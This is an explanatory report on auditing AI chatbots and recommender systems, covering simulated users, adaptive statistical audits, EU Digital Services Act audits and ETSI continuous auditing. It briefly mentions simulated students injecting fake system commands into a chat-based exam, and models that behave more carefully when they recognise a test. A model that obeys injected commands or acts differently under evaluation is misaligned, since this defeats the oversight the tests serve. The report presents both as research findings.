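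The evidence that EMPATH's scores match expert opinion is thin. Two psychologists compared pairs of conversations from a separate set, which a different judging model had scored. The model's rankings matched the first psychologist's in 76% of 21 cases and the second's in 60% of 15. The psychologists agreed with each other in 47% of 17 cases. Chacón Sartori also acknowledges that nobody has independently checked whether the simulated users write like real people in distress.

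### A chat-based exam with no failures

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) used simulated users to test an automated examiner that questions students in a typed conversation. One model asks the questions, while a second, hidden model grades the answers and decides what to ask next. Of the 11 simulated students, five were honest and varied in ability, and the other six used tactics such as making up facts or slipping fake system commands into their answers. A language model can't reliably pretend not to know a real topic, so the researchers invented a topic, the "Korvath Procedure", and gave each simulated student only the facts it was supposed to know.

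All 11 students received the expected grade. The conversations also passed all 619 automated checks, for instance that the interviewer never leaked the reference answers. If the checks were independent and drawn at random from real use, the zero-failure formula would put the failure rate below 0.5%. But the checks came from only 11 personas. With each persona as one trial, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%.

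Even that figure is too generous, because the 11 personas were not a random sample of real students. The researchers had also revised the system until it behaved as they wanted, so they would have reported a clean result for any version they released.

The clean result does show that this version could handle these 11 cases, and the provider can rerun them after every change. During the semester, a revision gave some of the weaker simulated students the wrong grades, and the checks caught the fault before real students used the new version.

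The simulated students had not exposed another fault in the exam, which gave students credit for facts that the interviewer had drawn out of them with detailed questions. After 41 attempts in a class of 11 real students, Challen and Zilles had a different model regrade the transcripts. It agreed exactly with only 35% of the original grades, and it gave the top grade only twice, compared with 20 times in the original grading. Much of the difference came from the credit for drawn-out facts. The second grading isn't necessarily right, since the two researchers agreed with each other on only six of ten transcripts. But they then added a simulated student that knows everything and volunteers nothing, and the exam gave it the highest grade when it should have received the second-highest at best.

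### What is standardised when the script is not

In a simulated-user test, a laboratory standardises the process that produces the user's messages, rather than the messages themselves as in a fixed benchmark. In the notation of the first section, it fixes the distribution Q from which the next message comes and lets the message vary. The American toy rules similarly have testers drop a toy in random orientations.

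To repeat such a test, another laboratory needs the same protocol, personas and grading. The protocol includes the version of the model that plays the user, its instructions, the turn limit, the stopping rule and how the tester resets the system between conversations. The grading includes the rubric, the judging model and the calculation that turns scores into a verdict. The two laboratories will get different transcripts but should get similar rates. In SIM-VAIL, about 75% of the variation in scores came from differences between combinations of profile and chatbot, and the rest came from differences between repeat runs of the same combination.

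Reproducibility is harder to achieve, because a laboratory's choice of model to play the user can bias its results in a way that rerunning the test does not remove. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a customer-service agent based on GPT-4o and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the makers of the benchmark had used, but Anthropic had already retired it. A standard that names a hosted model could therefore become unusable within a few years, while one that names an open model could last longer because laboratories can keep their own copies.

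Even a fixed simulator can favour one product over another. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes one that completed 62.8% of its tasks when the assistant reported only success or failure, but 92.8% when the assistant repeated what it had just tried. Without the reminders, the simulator lost track of its task. An assessor could easily mistake this gap for a difference in the assistants' abilities.

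*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses such lapses by keeping the simulated user's remaining goals in a list that the program updates at every turn. On shopping tasks, this raised a large Qwen model's instruction-following score from 73% to 91%. But a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may still not behave like a person.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Testers can prove that a failure is possible with a simulated user whose messages a real person might plausibly write. To estimate a failure rate, they need more realistic simulated users, which lead the system into failure as often as real users do.

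Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench to 451 people and 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 always serving as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Under a 70% minimum requirement, the agent would pass with that simulator but fail with people.

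The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all their details at once, and they seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, rather than to greater realism.

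The 63.6% is not a perfect benchmark either. The participants were also role-playing, and an automatic check of the final database determined whether the agent had succeeded. In 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, the participants thought the agent had done its job.

Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. Seshadri and colleagues selected 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer in five runs. They then gave the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

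Part of the first gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, and would then count as one of the hardest. This effect doesn't readily explain the second gap, although each level had only three tasks.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. The simulated success rate averaged 50% over the six levels. Participants who spoke Standard American English averaged 50.6%, but the simulation's typical error at any one level was 11.7 points. Speakers of African American Vernacular English averaged only 39.4%, and the typical error was 20.3 points. A provider that relied on the simulation would have overstated this group's success rate by more than ten points. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites another comparison in which simulated customers understated the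 real differences between groups.

The simulation also misrepresented why tasks failed. In samples of 45 failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but 24% of those with people. Most of the failures with people involved a customer's mistake or misunderstanding, so the provider might need to make the agent better at clearing up confusion.

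Simulated users are also poor judges of their own satisfaction. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that called a design package "perfect" although the agent had delivered no image files. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users announced their next action in 23.8% of their remarks, compared with 1.3% for people. An assistant tested with such users would have to infer much less.

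The evidence is better for using simulators to compare products. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations between people and AI assistants about maths problems and document writing. Simulators that received a profile of the user's background and writing style reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. Such a simulator could help a school choose between two AI tutors of clearly different quality. It is less useful for checking whether a product meets a minimum score, because it could rank every product correctly and still add 14 points to each score.

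Giving the simulator more human traits doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave it instructions based on the differences they had found, which made some of its habits more human. But its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also found that personas can make a simulator more lifelike but its outcomes less like human ones. Testers can't simply apply a correction either, because, as *Wrong Together* (2026) points out, the correction itself needs checking against human data.

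Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, covering each domain and both easy and hard cases. This design has the same two stages as running a large test through an API and repeating a sample of it on the website. Repeating tasks with people only helps if the participants include the groups for whom the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

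Some models can also tell a simulated test from real use, and may behave more carefully when they recognise a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot remarked that it was being audited, but a model could recognise a test without saying so. A good result in simulation is therefore weaker evidence than the same result in ordinary use, however many conversations the tester runs.

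### Choosing each test after seeing the last

In the tests so far, the tester chose the personas or tasks in advance. An auditor can often find faults faster by following up on earlier answers. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this. It first talks to an agent and extracts the rules that the agent seems to follow. For example, a bank's agent might raise a customer's cash machine limit only after the customer has confirmed two of four personal details. The program then writes tests that meet each rule and tests that break it, such as a request from a customer who gives only one detail. It learns from each result which kinds of variation to try next.

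This selectivity is useful because there are far too many combinations to test them all. One experiment had 11,466 possible pairings of a rule with a variation, and the program could try only 400. When the researchers planted eight faults in an airline agent and eight in a shop agent, its tests detected all eight in the airline agent and four in the shop agent.

As with red teaming, the share of tests that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Standard significance tests are also invalid if the auditor uses the results to decide when to stop. An auditor who recalculates the p-value after every test and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will eventually reject any system, even one that meets the requirement.

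### Betting against the system

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the hypothesis is that, whichever test the auditor picks, the system fails it at most 5% of the time. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on a failure before each test. A failure multiplies the stake by 5.75, and a pass multiplies it by 0.75.

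If the hypothesis is true, the auditor can do no better than to pick tests that fail exactly 5% of the time. The stake then changes on average by a factor of

0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1.

So the stake can't grow on average, whichever tests the auditor picks. By Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches 20 will wrongly reject a sound system at most 5% of the time, however the tests were chosen and whenever the audit stops.

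Say the first test fails, the second passes and the third fails. The stake goes from 1 to 5.75, then to about 4.3, and then to

5.75 × 0.75 × 5.75 ≈ 24.8.

The auditor can reject after three tests. If ten passes had followed the first failure instead, the stake would have fallen to about 0.3.

The two multipliers are likelihood ratios, each dividing the probability of a result if the failure rate were 28.75% by its probability if the rate were 5%. A failure gives 0.2875 / 0.05 = 5.75, and a pass gives 0.7125 / 0.95 = 0.75. If the auditor finds a group of tests that fails 28.75% of the time, the stake typically reaches 20 after about ten tests. The stake tends to grow only when the failure rate is above about 14%, so it tends to shrink for a group that fails 10% of the time, even though that is twice the limit. The method limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% but does not limit the chance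 of missing a fault.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues improve the odds of finding faults by adjusting the size of the bet to the failure rate seen so far, and by dividing the stake among many possible starting points so that a slow start doesn't use it all up. After ten early passes, an undivided stake would be down to 0.06. In their simulations, an auditor who already knew where the fault was could reject after 15 to 25 tests. They also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The program that chose the tests came to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the categories.

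Those experiments tested single items. For a chatbot, each test would have to be a whole conversation from the same starting state, and the provider must not update the system during the audit. The verdicts also have to be correct. Suppose a chatbot truly fails 2% of the time, and the judging model catches every failure but also flags 5% of harmless conversations. It then reports failures in

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%

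of conversations. The stake now grows by 9.5% per test on average, and the 5% guarantee no longer holds. The laboratory could avoid this by having people confirm each failure before it counts.

### From a passed audit to a certificate

If the stake never reaches 20, the system may be sound or the auditor may have missed the groups it fails. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues therefore add a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within m tests and keep testing failing groups from then on. The system passes the audit if the results reject this hypothesis.

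With a budget of 40 tests, an auditor could multiply a second stake, from the 40th test onwards, by 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04 after each pass and by 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 after each failure. The stake would need 73 passes in a row to reach 20. The researchers prove that no valid method can usefully do this before the budget is spent, because its chance of correctly passing a sound system would not exceed its permitted error rate.

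A pass shows only that at least one group the auditor tested from that point on met the standard. To turn it into a certificate that no failing group exists, three further conditions must hold:

- If a failing group exists, the auditor's strategy must eventually settle on failing groups. The researchers call this asymptotic consistency.
- The budget must be large enough. The proof applies as the budget grows without limit, and it doesn't say how large a finite budget has to be.
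- The auditor must draw tests from each group as they occur in real use, and each group must make up at least a set share of that use.

Random sampling combined with a suitable learning method can meet the first condition in theory, but a red team that relies on hunches can't guarantee meeting it. In the simulations, auditors with weak strategies often passed systems that had a serious fault. It is hard to judge whether the second condition holds for a chatbot, because the simulations allowed up to 250 tests on a set of 448 science questions, and conversations can differ in far more ways.

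The minimum group size also affects what the certificate means. Suppose a group must contain at least 5% of all conversations, and at most 5% of the conversations in any such group may fail. If 0.2% of all conversations always fail, they make up at most 4% of any such group, so the chatbot could qualify while failing in 2,000 of every million conversations.

Simulated users make the third condition especially hard to meet. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues say that when an auditor must generate the tests, the result applies to the population its generator produces, which only approximates the real one. If a simulator is too polite or reveals too much at once, even a perfectly consistent auditor with an unlimited budget would certify the chatbot only for users who behave that way.

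## Audits of recommender systems

Recommender systems choose the videos in TikTok's feed and the suggestions beside a YouTube video. Their users mostly click, watch and scroll, which a program can easily imitate, whereas it has trouble imitating a worried patient's messages. EU law already requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year, and the published audit reports show how auditors deal with a system that adapts to each user.

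### From one click to the next feed

A recommender chooses what to show, records what the user clicks on or watches, updates its profile of that user and then chooses again. Suppose a teenager clicks on 30% of the dieting videos she sees and 20% of everything else, and the service makes the mix in tomorrow's feed match the mix in today's clicks. If dieting videos make up a share r of today's feed, tomorrow's share is

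0.3r / (0.3r + 0.2(1 − r)).

The share rises from 50% to 60% the next day, 88% after five days and 98% after ten. Her taste hasn't changed since the first day, when she only mildly preferred these videos. Real recommenders use many more signals and usually mix in some variety, so they don't necessarily go this far.

The service also retrains its model on everyone's clicks, so a boy who has never watched dieting videos may start to see them because users with similar histories clicked on them.

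### What a click log leaves out

An auditor might find that 90% of a user's clicks went to dieting videos. This could happen on a service where these videos make up half of her feed and she clicks on 36% of them but 4% of the rest. It could also happen on a service where they make up 90% of her feed and she clicks on 20% of the videos she sees, whatever the topic. Her preference for dieting videos explains the result on the first service, while the second showed her mostly dieting videos.

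An auditor with a record of the whole feed could tell the two services apart, but could not tell why the second feed contained so many dieting videos. The service may promote them to everyone, or the user may have clicked on them eagerly last month.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes a customer who is looking at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. In a count of clicks, that visit is attributed to the recommender, but the customer might have searched for a hat anyway. Roughly 10% to 30% of websites' activity had been attributed to recommenders this way, which is probably too much. To measure the real effect, an auditor has to estimate what the same customer would have done without the recommendation, which logs don't record.

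### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people. According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, their providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to minors and to mental well-being. They must also offer at least one recommender option that does not use profiling. Article 37 requires an independent audit of compliance with these duties at least once a year. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor must have no conflict of interest, according to the text on Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* page.

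*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for audits. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute, or explain why they cannot. The regulation gives no percentage for this level, so it cannot be compared with the 95% confidence of a statistical test. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor bases the audit criteria on benchmarks that the provider supplies, but may criticise those benchmarks.

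The auditor must always test the provider's internal controls, such as a rule that engineers review every change to the feed. Under Article 10 of the regulation, it must test the recommender itself only if it has reasonable doubts about the information it has received or considers a test necessary. According to the recitals, methods for auditing algorithmic systems "should include tests", for example in a simulated environment or by collecting data from the live service, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law. An auditor could therefore confirm that engineers reviewed every change without checking what the feed shows to minors.

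The rules on sampling suit interactive systems better. Samples must represent the whole audited period and take account of personalisation and changes to the service. The European Commission suggests sampling from each group that personalisation creates, or justifying the margin of error. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing content samples to suit each risk. These samples work well for estimating how much illegal material a platform hosts. For a recommender, the auditor also needs samples of feeds, because self-harm videos might make up 0.1% of all videos but 40% of what one user sees.

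These rules will soon apply to a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. It has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Under the delegated regulation, the first audited period starts four months after designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of the period's start. ChatGPT's first audit report is therefore due around the end of 2027.

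### How auditors tested recommenders

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. All four platforms had to give users control over their recommendations, but the auditors checked this in different ways.

The accounting firm EY carried out Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), which covers August 2023 to May 2024. The auditors changed the recommender options, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the options influence the recommender's main parameters. This tested the recommender itself, but the published description does not show how large the influence was or mention a control account. YouTube gives different recommendations even to two accounts with identical histories, so some of the difference could have been chance. If 12 of 30 recommendations changed after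 a user switched an option, but ten changed for an identical account whose options stayed the same, the option would account for only about two of the changes.

For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users could easily find and change their recommender option, but did not establish how the option affected the feed. Solarova and colleagues found EY's two reports nearly identical in methods and conclusions, although the platforms have different users.

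TikTok's auditor, KPMG, could not determine whether the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audited period because it lacked "sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" that TikTok had made to its recommenders. KPMG was open about this limit, which is an example of the changing-object problem described in the first section. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones on evidence that Solarova and colleagues consider no stronger. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, and the confidential versions may describe more testing. But auditors have a reason to disclose less about the limits of their evidence if they expect disclosure to hurt the clients who pay them.

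X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was also open about what it could not assess. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) leaves out every duty for which FTI had too little evidence to reach any level of assurance. FTI also gave negative opinions in areas that the Commission was investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), this broke with the practice that the larger firms were trying to establish. X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round, while the other platforms kept their auditors. The timing suggests that X may have switched because of FTI's audit, but does not prove it.

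The DSA Observatory read most of the first audit reports, which came from 19 providers. Its *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised auditors for seeming reluctant to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those involving recommenders. In the second round, according to KPMG, auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties. The Commission's requests for information instead focused most on risk assessment, followed by recommender systems. This difference may partly be due to auditors declining to judge matters already under investigation, as KPMG did with TikTok's general duty to protect minors.

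The evidence in annual audits is also old by the time the public can read it. EY's second audit of Google's services covered June 2024 to May 2025 and finished on 27 August 2025. Platforms publish the reports up to three months after the audit ends, so some of the evidence was almost 18 months old at publication.

Platforms had published only some of their 2026 reports by 1 December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety dominates this round. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after rejecting its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Pornhub had kept FTI as its auditor after the first such rating, so a critical auditor does not always lose the client. Scott and Jahangir also caution that these documents don't establish whether companies keep their users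 safe.

A user group and an auditor can reach different conclusions about the same duty. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) complained that YouTube makes its option for recommendations without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to reach. The complaint does not establish a breach, and YouTube may have changed the option since EY's first audit. But an auditor can confirm that an option works without checking whether ordinary users manage to turn it on.

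### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to stop its For You feed from drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still contest it.

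The Commission's concern is that such a feed becomes more repetitive as the user interacts with similar videos, even though each video may be harmless on its own. To test for this, an auditor has to follow accounts through many videos and measure how the mix changes. A single comparison before and after a change of settings, like EY's on YouTube, would miss it. The Commission also found that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly. An auditor therefore has to check whether the risk assessment analyses the problem properly, as well as whether it mentions it.

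In July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made a similar accusation against Meta. The accusation covers infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as the personalised recommenders. A test of the recommender alone would miss any harm that depends on how these features work together, such as if autoplay keeps people watching videos they would otherwise have skipped.

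### Automated accounts with scripted behaviour

Solarova and colleagues want DSA auditors to simulate users and observe how the recommender responds, as outside researchers have done for years. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues set out the method for online platforms, based on studies of housing discrimination in which matched applicants of different races ask about the same flat. Online, the researcher creates accounts that differ in one respect, such as stated age or viewing history, and compares what the platform shows each one.

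*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 fake accounts, 60 for each of six political groups. Each account had its own phone number, and all of them posed as men aged 30 to 40. Using the same gender and age range makes the groups easier to compare but provides no evidence about women or teenagers. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content. The researchers also estimated what the feeds would have contained if recommendations had been based on observable measures of engagement, such as views, likes and shares. These measures did not explain the skew.

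Scripted accounts let an auditor check a platform's claims without the platform's cooperation. In a study cited by Solarova and colleagues, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have misdescribed the recommender.

The weakness of audits that use scripted bots is that the script may not match how people behave. A bot that always clicks on the first suggestion, for example, shows where the recommender leads someone with no preferences, and few users are like that. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* warns that researchers without data on real activity may overlook or underestimate the ways people reach problematic content. Small choices in the script, such as session length, can also change the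 result.

### Data from real users

Users can instead donate their data by installing a browser plug-in that records what the platform shows them or by handing over their history. The auditor then sees real habits and personalisation. *Systematic review* covers research on YouTube and problematic content. Most of the studies it covers ignored personalisation, and only two of the most recent used a plug-in to follow real users.

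Volunteers may differ from other users, and the people most at risk are often rare. In the YouTube data described below, heavy viewers of far-right videos accounted for about 1% of the histories, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 11. Many data sets record what people watched but not the suggestions they ignored. Even a complete record can't show what a user would have watched without the recommender.

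### Bots that copy a viewer and then follow a rule

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined real viewing histories with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024). They took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right content, and 58 of the histories came from the two most extreme groups.

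For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube's recommender had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the real user's next 60 videos. The other three chose their next 60 by a fixed rule:

- the first video in the sidebar
- a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel and calculated

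preference = average score of the user's videos − average score of the rule-following bot's videos.

For far-right viewers, a positive result means the user chose more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied. The researchers repeated the experiment an average of 2.6 times per history because identical accounts received different suggestions.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average than the bots that copied real users. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. For the bot that took the top sidebar suggestion, each additional far-right video widened the gap by about 0.003, so thirty more would widen it by roughly one standard deviation of the scores (0.08).

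In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. The sidebar suggestions became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but made no difference in the sidebar.

These results describe YouTube on desktop computers in early 2023. YouTube had changed its recommender substantially in 2019, and nobody can recreate the old version to check earlier claims that it radicalised people. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which might have affected how the recommender responded.

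The comparison also can't fully separate users' preferences from the recommender's influence, because the real users' recorded choices were already shaped in some part by recommendations. The experiment measures what happens when someone stops choosing and follows the suggestions, not what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything or whether years of recommendations had shaped their tastes. All the bots also used a recommender that YouTube had trained on everyone's clicks, so the effect of that training does not appear in the difference between them.

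*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* later tested how recommendations affect people's attitudes. Participants chose up to five videos in a row, each from a set of four. One version of the recommender mostly offered videos from the same political side as the last one they watched, and the other offered an equal mix. The effects on polarisation were limited, which fits the finding that YouTube's recommender was not the main cause of partisan viewing. But one short session can't rule out an effect that builds up over months. The Republican skew on TikTok doesn't contradict either result, because it concerns another platform and the balance between parties.

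### What carries over to chatbots with memory

Scripted accounts, which are used to audit recommender systems, also work for some tests of conversational AI systems. A tester can mention a diet in several conversations on one account, then ask for dinner ideas from both that account and a new one. The difference between the replies shows the effect of memory, provided that the tester repeats the question enough times to average out random variation. Longer conversations require a simulated user instead of a fixed script.

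Donated data also work well for auditing chatbots. They have one advantage over donated data from recommender systems, which is that a chat log contains everything the user read, while many viewing records omit the suggestions that users ignored. But people tell chatbots things they would not want an auditor to read, so volunteers may be even less typical of users than those who donate viewing records. Chat logs also omit the chatbot's hidden instructions and may omit stored memories that influenced a reply.

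Counterfactual bots are much harder to use in chatbot audits. A bot can watch any public YouTube video whether or not the recommender suggests it, so it can copy a viewing history exactly. If a bot sends a real user's messages to a chatbot, the later messages may not fit the chatbot's new replies, as also happens when logged conversations are replayed. The chatbot may also store different memories from those in the user's account.

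The provider could solve this problem by copying a consenting user's stored memory into several test accounts. The auditor would send the same opening message to accounts with and without the memory, then compare the first replies to isolate the memory's effect. After that, some accounts could follow a simple rule, such as accepting whatever the chatbot offers to do next. The European Commission's audit rules already entitle auditors to use a provider's testing environments, so ChatGPT's first DSA auditor could ask OpenAI to set this up.

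The experiment on how quickly YouTube's recommendations stop reflecting a viewer's old habits is easier to adapt to chatbots. In the first section's example, a user mentions in March that she wants to lose weight. An auditor could have a test account say the same, then say it has given up the diet, and count the conversations until the dinner suggestions it receives match those given to an account that never mentioned a diet. The suggestions might never match if the chatbot keeps the old note and continues to use it.

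## Assessment that continues after release

An annual audit often describes a system that has changed by the time anyone reads the report. ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, published in January 2026, sets out a method for continuous auditing, in which software repeatedly checks a running AI system against preset thresholds. ETSI offers this as one way to meet the AI Act's duties, including monitoring under Article 72. The act doesn't require the method, though ETSI expects future harmonised standards to call for something like it.

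### From requirements to a conformity status

ETSI divides the process into six phases and matches each to a step in a traditional audit:

| Phase | Continuous audit | Traditional audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The provider keeps a standing list of the requirements that apply | The auditor identifies the requirements once per audit |
| Translation into metrics | The provider gives each requirement a metric, a threshold and a frequency that software can read | The auditor assesses risks and plans the work |
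| Evidence gathering | Programs collect logs, outputs and model data | The auditor interviews staff, observes and reads documents |
| Findings | Software compares each result with its threshold | The auditor weighs the evidence, often using judgement |
| Reporting | Each cycle updates the conformity status | The auditor issues one formal report |
| Follow-up | The next cycle measures whether a correction worked | The auditor checks corrections separately |

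The provider does the scoping and translation even when an outside body judges the results. ETSI sets no thresholds, but the provider must justify each one by the system's intended use. The provider may also exclude a risk from the assessment by accepting it. For example, a tutoring company that accepted the risk of pupils relying too heavily on its AI tutor would not have to measure that reliance under this method.

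A new assessment cycle starts on a schedule, when the provider deploys a new model, or after an event such as a sudden shift in the data. If the results miss the thresholds, the conformity status has to be "either revoked or adjusted". With weekly checks, a system could lose its status within a week. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that a certification body's software would renew or revoke using live data.

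The chair of ETSI's AI working group, quoted in Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*, describes the method as bridging the gap between legal obligations and AI systems in the field. This depends mostly on how well the obligations are translated into metrics. The software detects only departures from its metrics, so it can miss an unlisted problem that a human auditor reading the evidence at the end might notice. ETSI has stakeholders review the metrics at the start and again after significant changes, so a problem missed in the first review could stay outside the audit for a long time.

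One assessment can also draw on another. The tutoring company from the section on AI law could have its software check the model supplier's latest assessment results, and might learn of a decline without waiting for the supplier to announce it. But those results would cover the supplier's model without the memory and instructions the tutor adds.

### Random variation and revocation

ETSI requires providers to identify known sources of uncertainty, including nondeterminism in the AI system and the measuring tools, and to describe how repeatable the measurements are. If a tool contains AI, such as a judging model, the uncertainty assessment must cover that too. But ETSI only recommends that providers quantify the variability "or otherwise" document it, so a provider could apparently comply by writing that results vary from run to run.

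A weekly sample of 5,000 outputs is too small for a rule that can revoke a system's status. Suppose a system is allowed to leak personal data in at most 0.5% of its outputs, which is 25 leaks in a sample of 5,000 independent outputs. A system with a true rate of 0.4% would average 20 leaks a week, but by chance it would exceed 25 in about 11% of weeks. It would therefore fail about six times a year without having changed. A system with a true rate of 0.6%, which is above the limit, would still pass about one week in five.

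A guard band would reduce wrong passes but increase wrong failures. The betting method from the section on simulated users limits false alarms no matter how often the tester checks the results, though it may take longer to react to a small excess. ETSI does not prescribe either method.

### A support assistant that passes

In ETSI's first worked example, a fictional company uses an assistant to read customers' support tickets, summarise them and draft replies for human staff. The assistant's answers and logs must contain no readable personal data. To check this, the company measures the share of outputs and log entries in which a detector finds personal data, and sets a limit of 0.5%. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detectors raise false alarms.

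The detector combines a model that recognises names with a search for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. It runs weekly and whenever the company deploys a new version. The sample report for July 2025 gives a rate of 0.3%, so the assistant passes.

That report states neither the number of outputs nor a margin of error. Three detections in 1,000 independent outputs would give a detection rate of 0.3% with a 95% upper limit of about 0.8%, which doesn't support a pass. With 300 detections in 100,000, the upper limit would be about 0.33%.

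Even a very large sample measures only how often the detector finds something. If it finds a share s of the real leaks and wrongly flags a share f of the clean outputs, then

detected rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

A reported leak rate of 0.3% can correspond to different true rates, depending on the detector's errors. If the detector finds only half the leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.3% / 0.5 = 0.6%, and the assistant should fail. If it finds half the leaks but also flags 0.2% of clean outputs, the true rate is about 0.2%, and the assistant's pass is justified.

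The company could estimate s, the share of leaks the detector finds, by planting invented names and phone numbers in test outputs. If the detector found 200 of 400, the estimate would be 50%, give or take 5 points. Real leaks may be harder to spot than planted ones, for instance when a customer's name is also an ordinary word.

The average can also hide a group of customers whom the assistant serves badly. Suppose all 300 detections come from tickets into which customers have pasted long email threads, and these tickets account for 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs. The rate for that group is

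300 / 2,000 = 15%,

or 30 times the limit. Counting log entries together with outputs can have a similar effect. If 90,000 of the 100,000 items were routine log lines without personal data, the 300 detections would amount to 3% of the actual outputs. Separate rates for replies, logs and types of ticket would reveal both problems, provided that the company thought to separate them.

### The drift index

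ETSI's second example is a model that forecasts demand for an online shop. Its provider wants to know when current sales data no longer resemble the data used in training. It uses the population stability index (PSI), which sorts the data into categories and compares each category's share in training, pᵢ, with its current share, qᵢ:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The index is zero if nothing has moved. If garden furniture made up half the orders in training and three quarters of them last week, it is

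0.25 × ln(0.75 / 0.50) − 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.50) ≈ 0.27.

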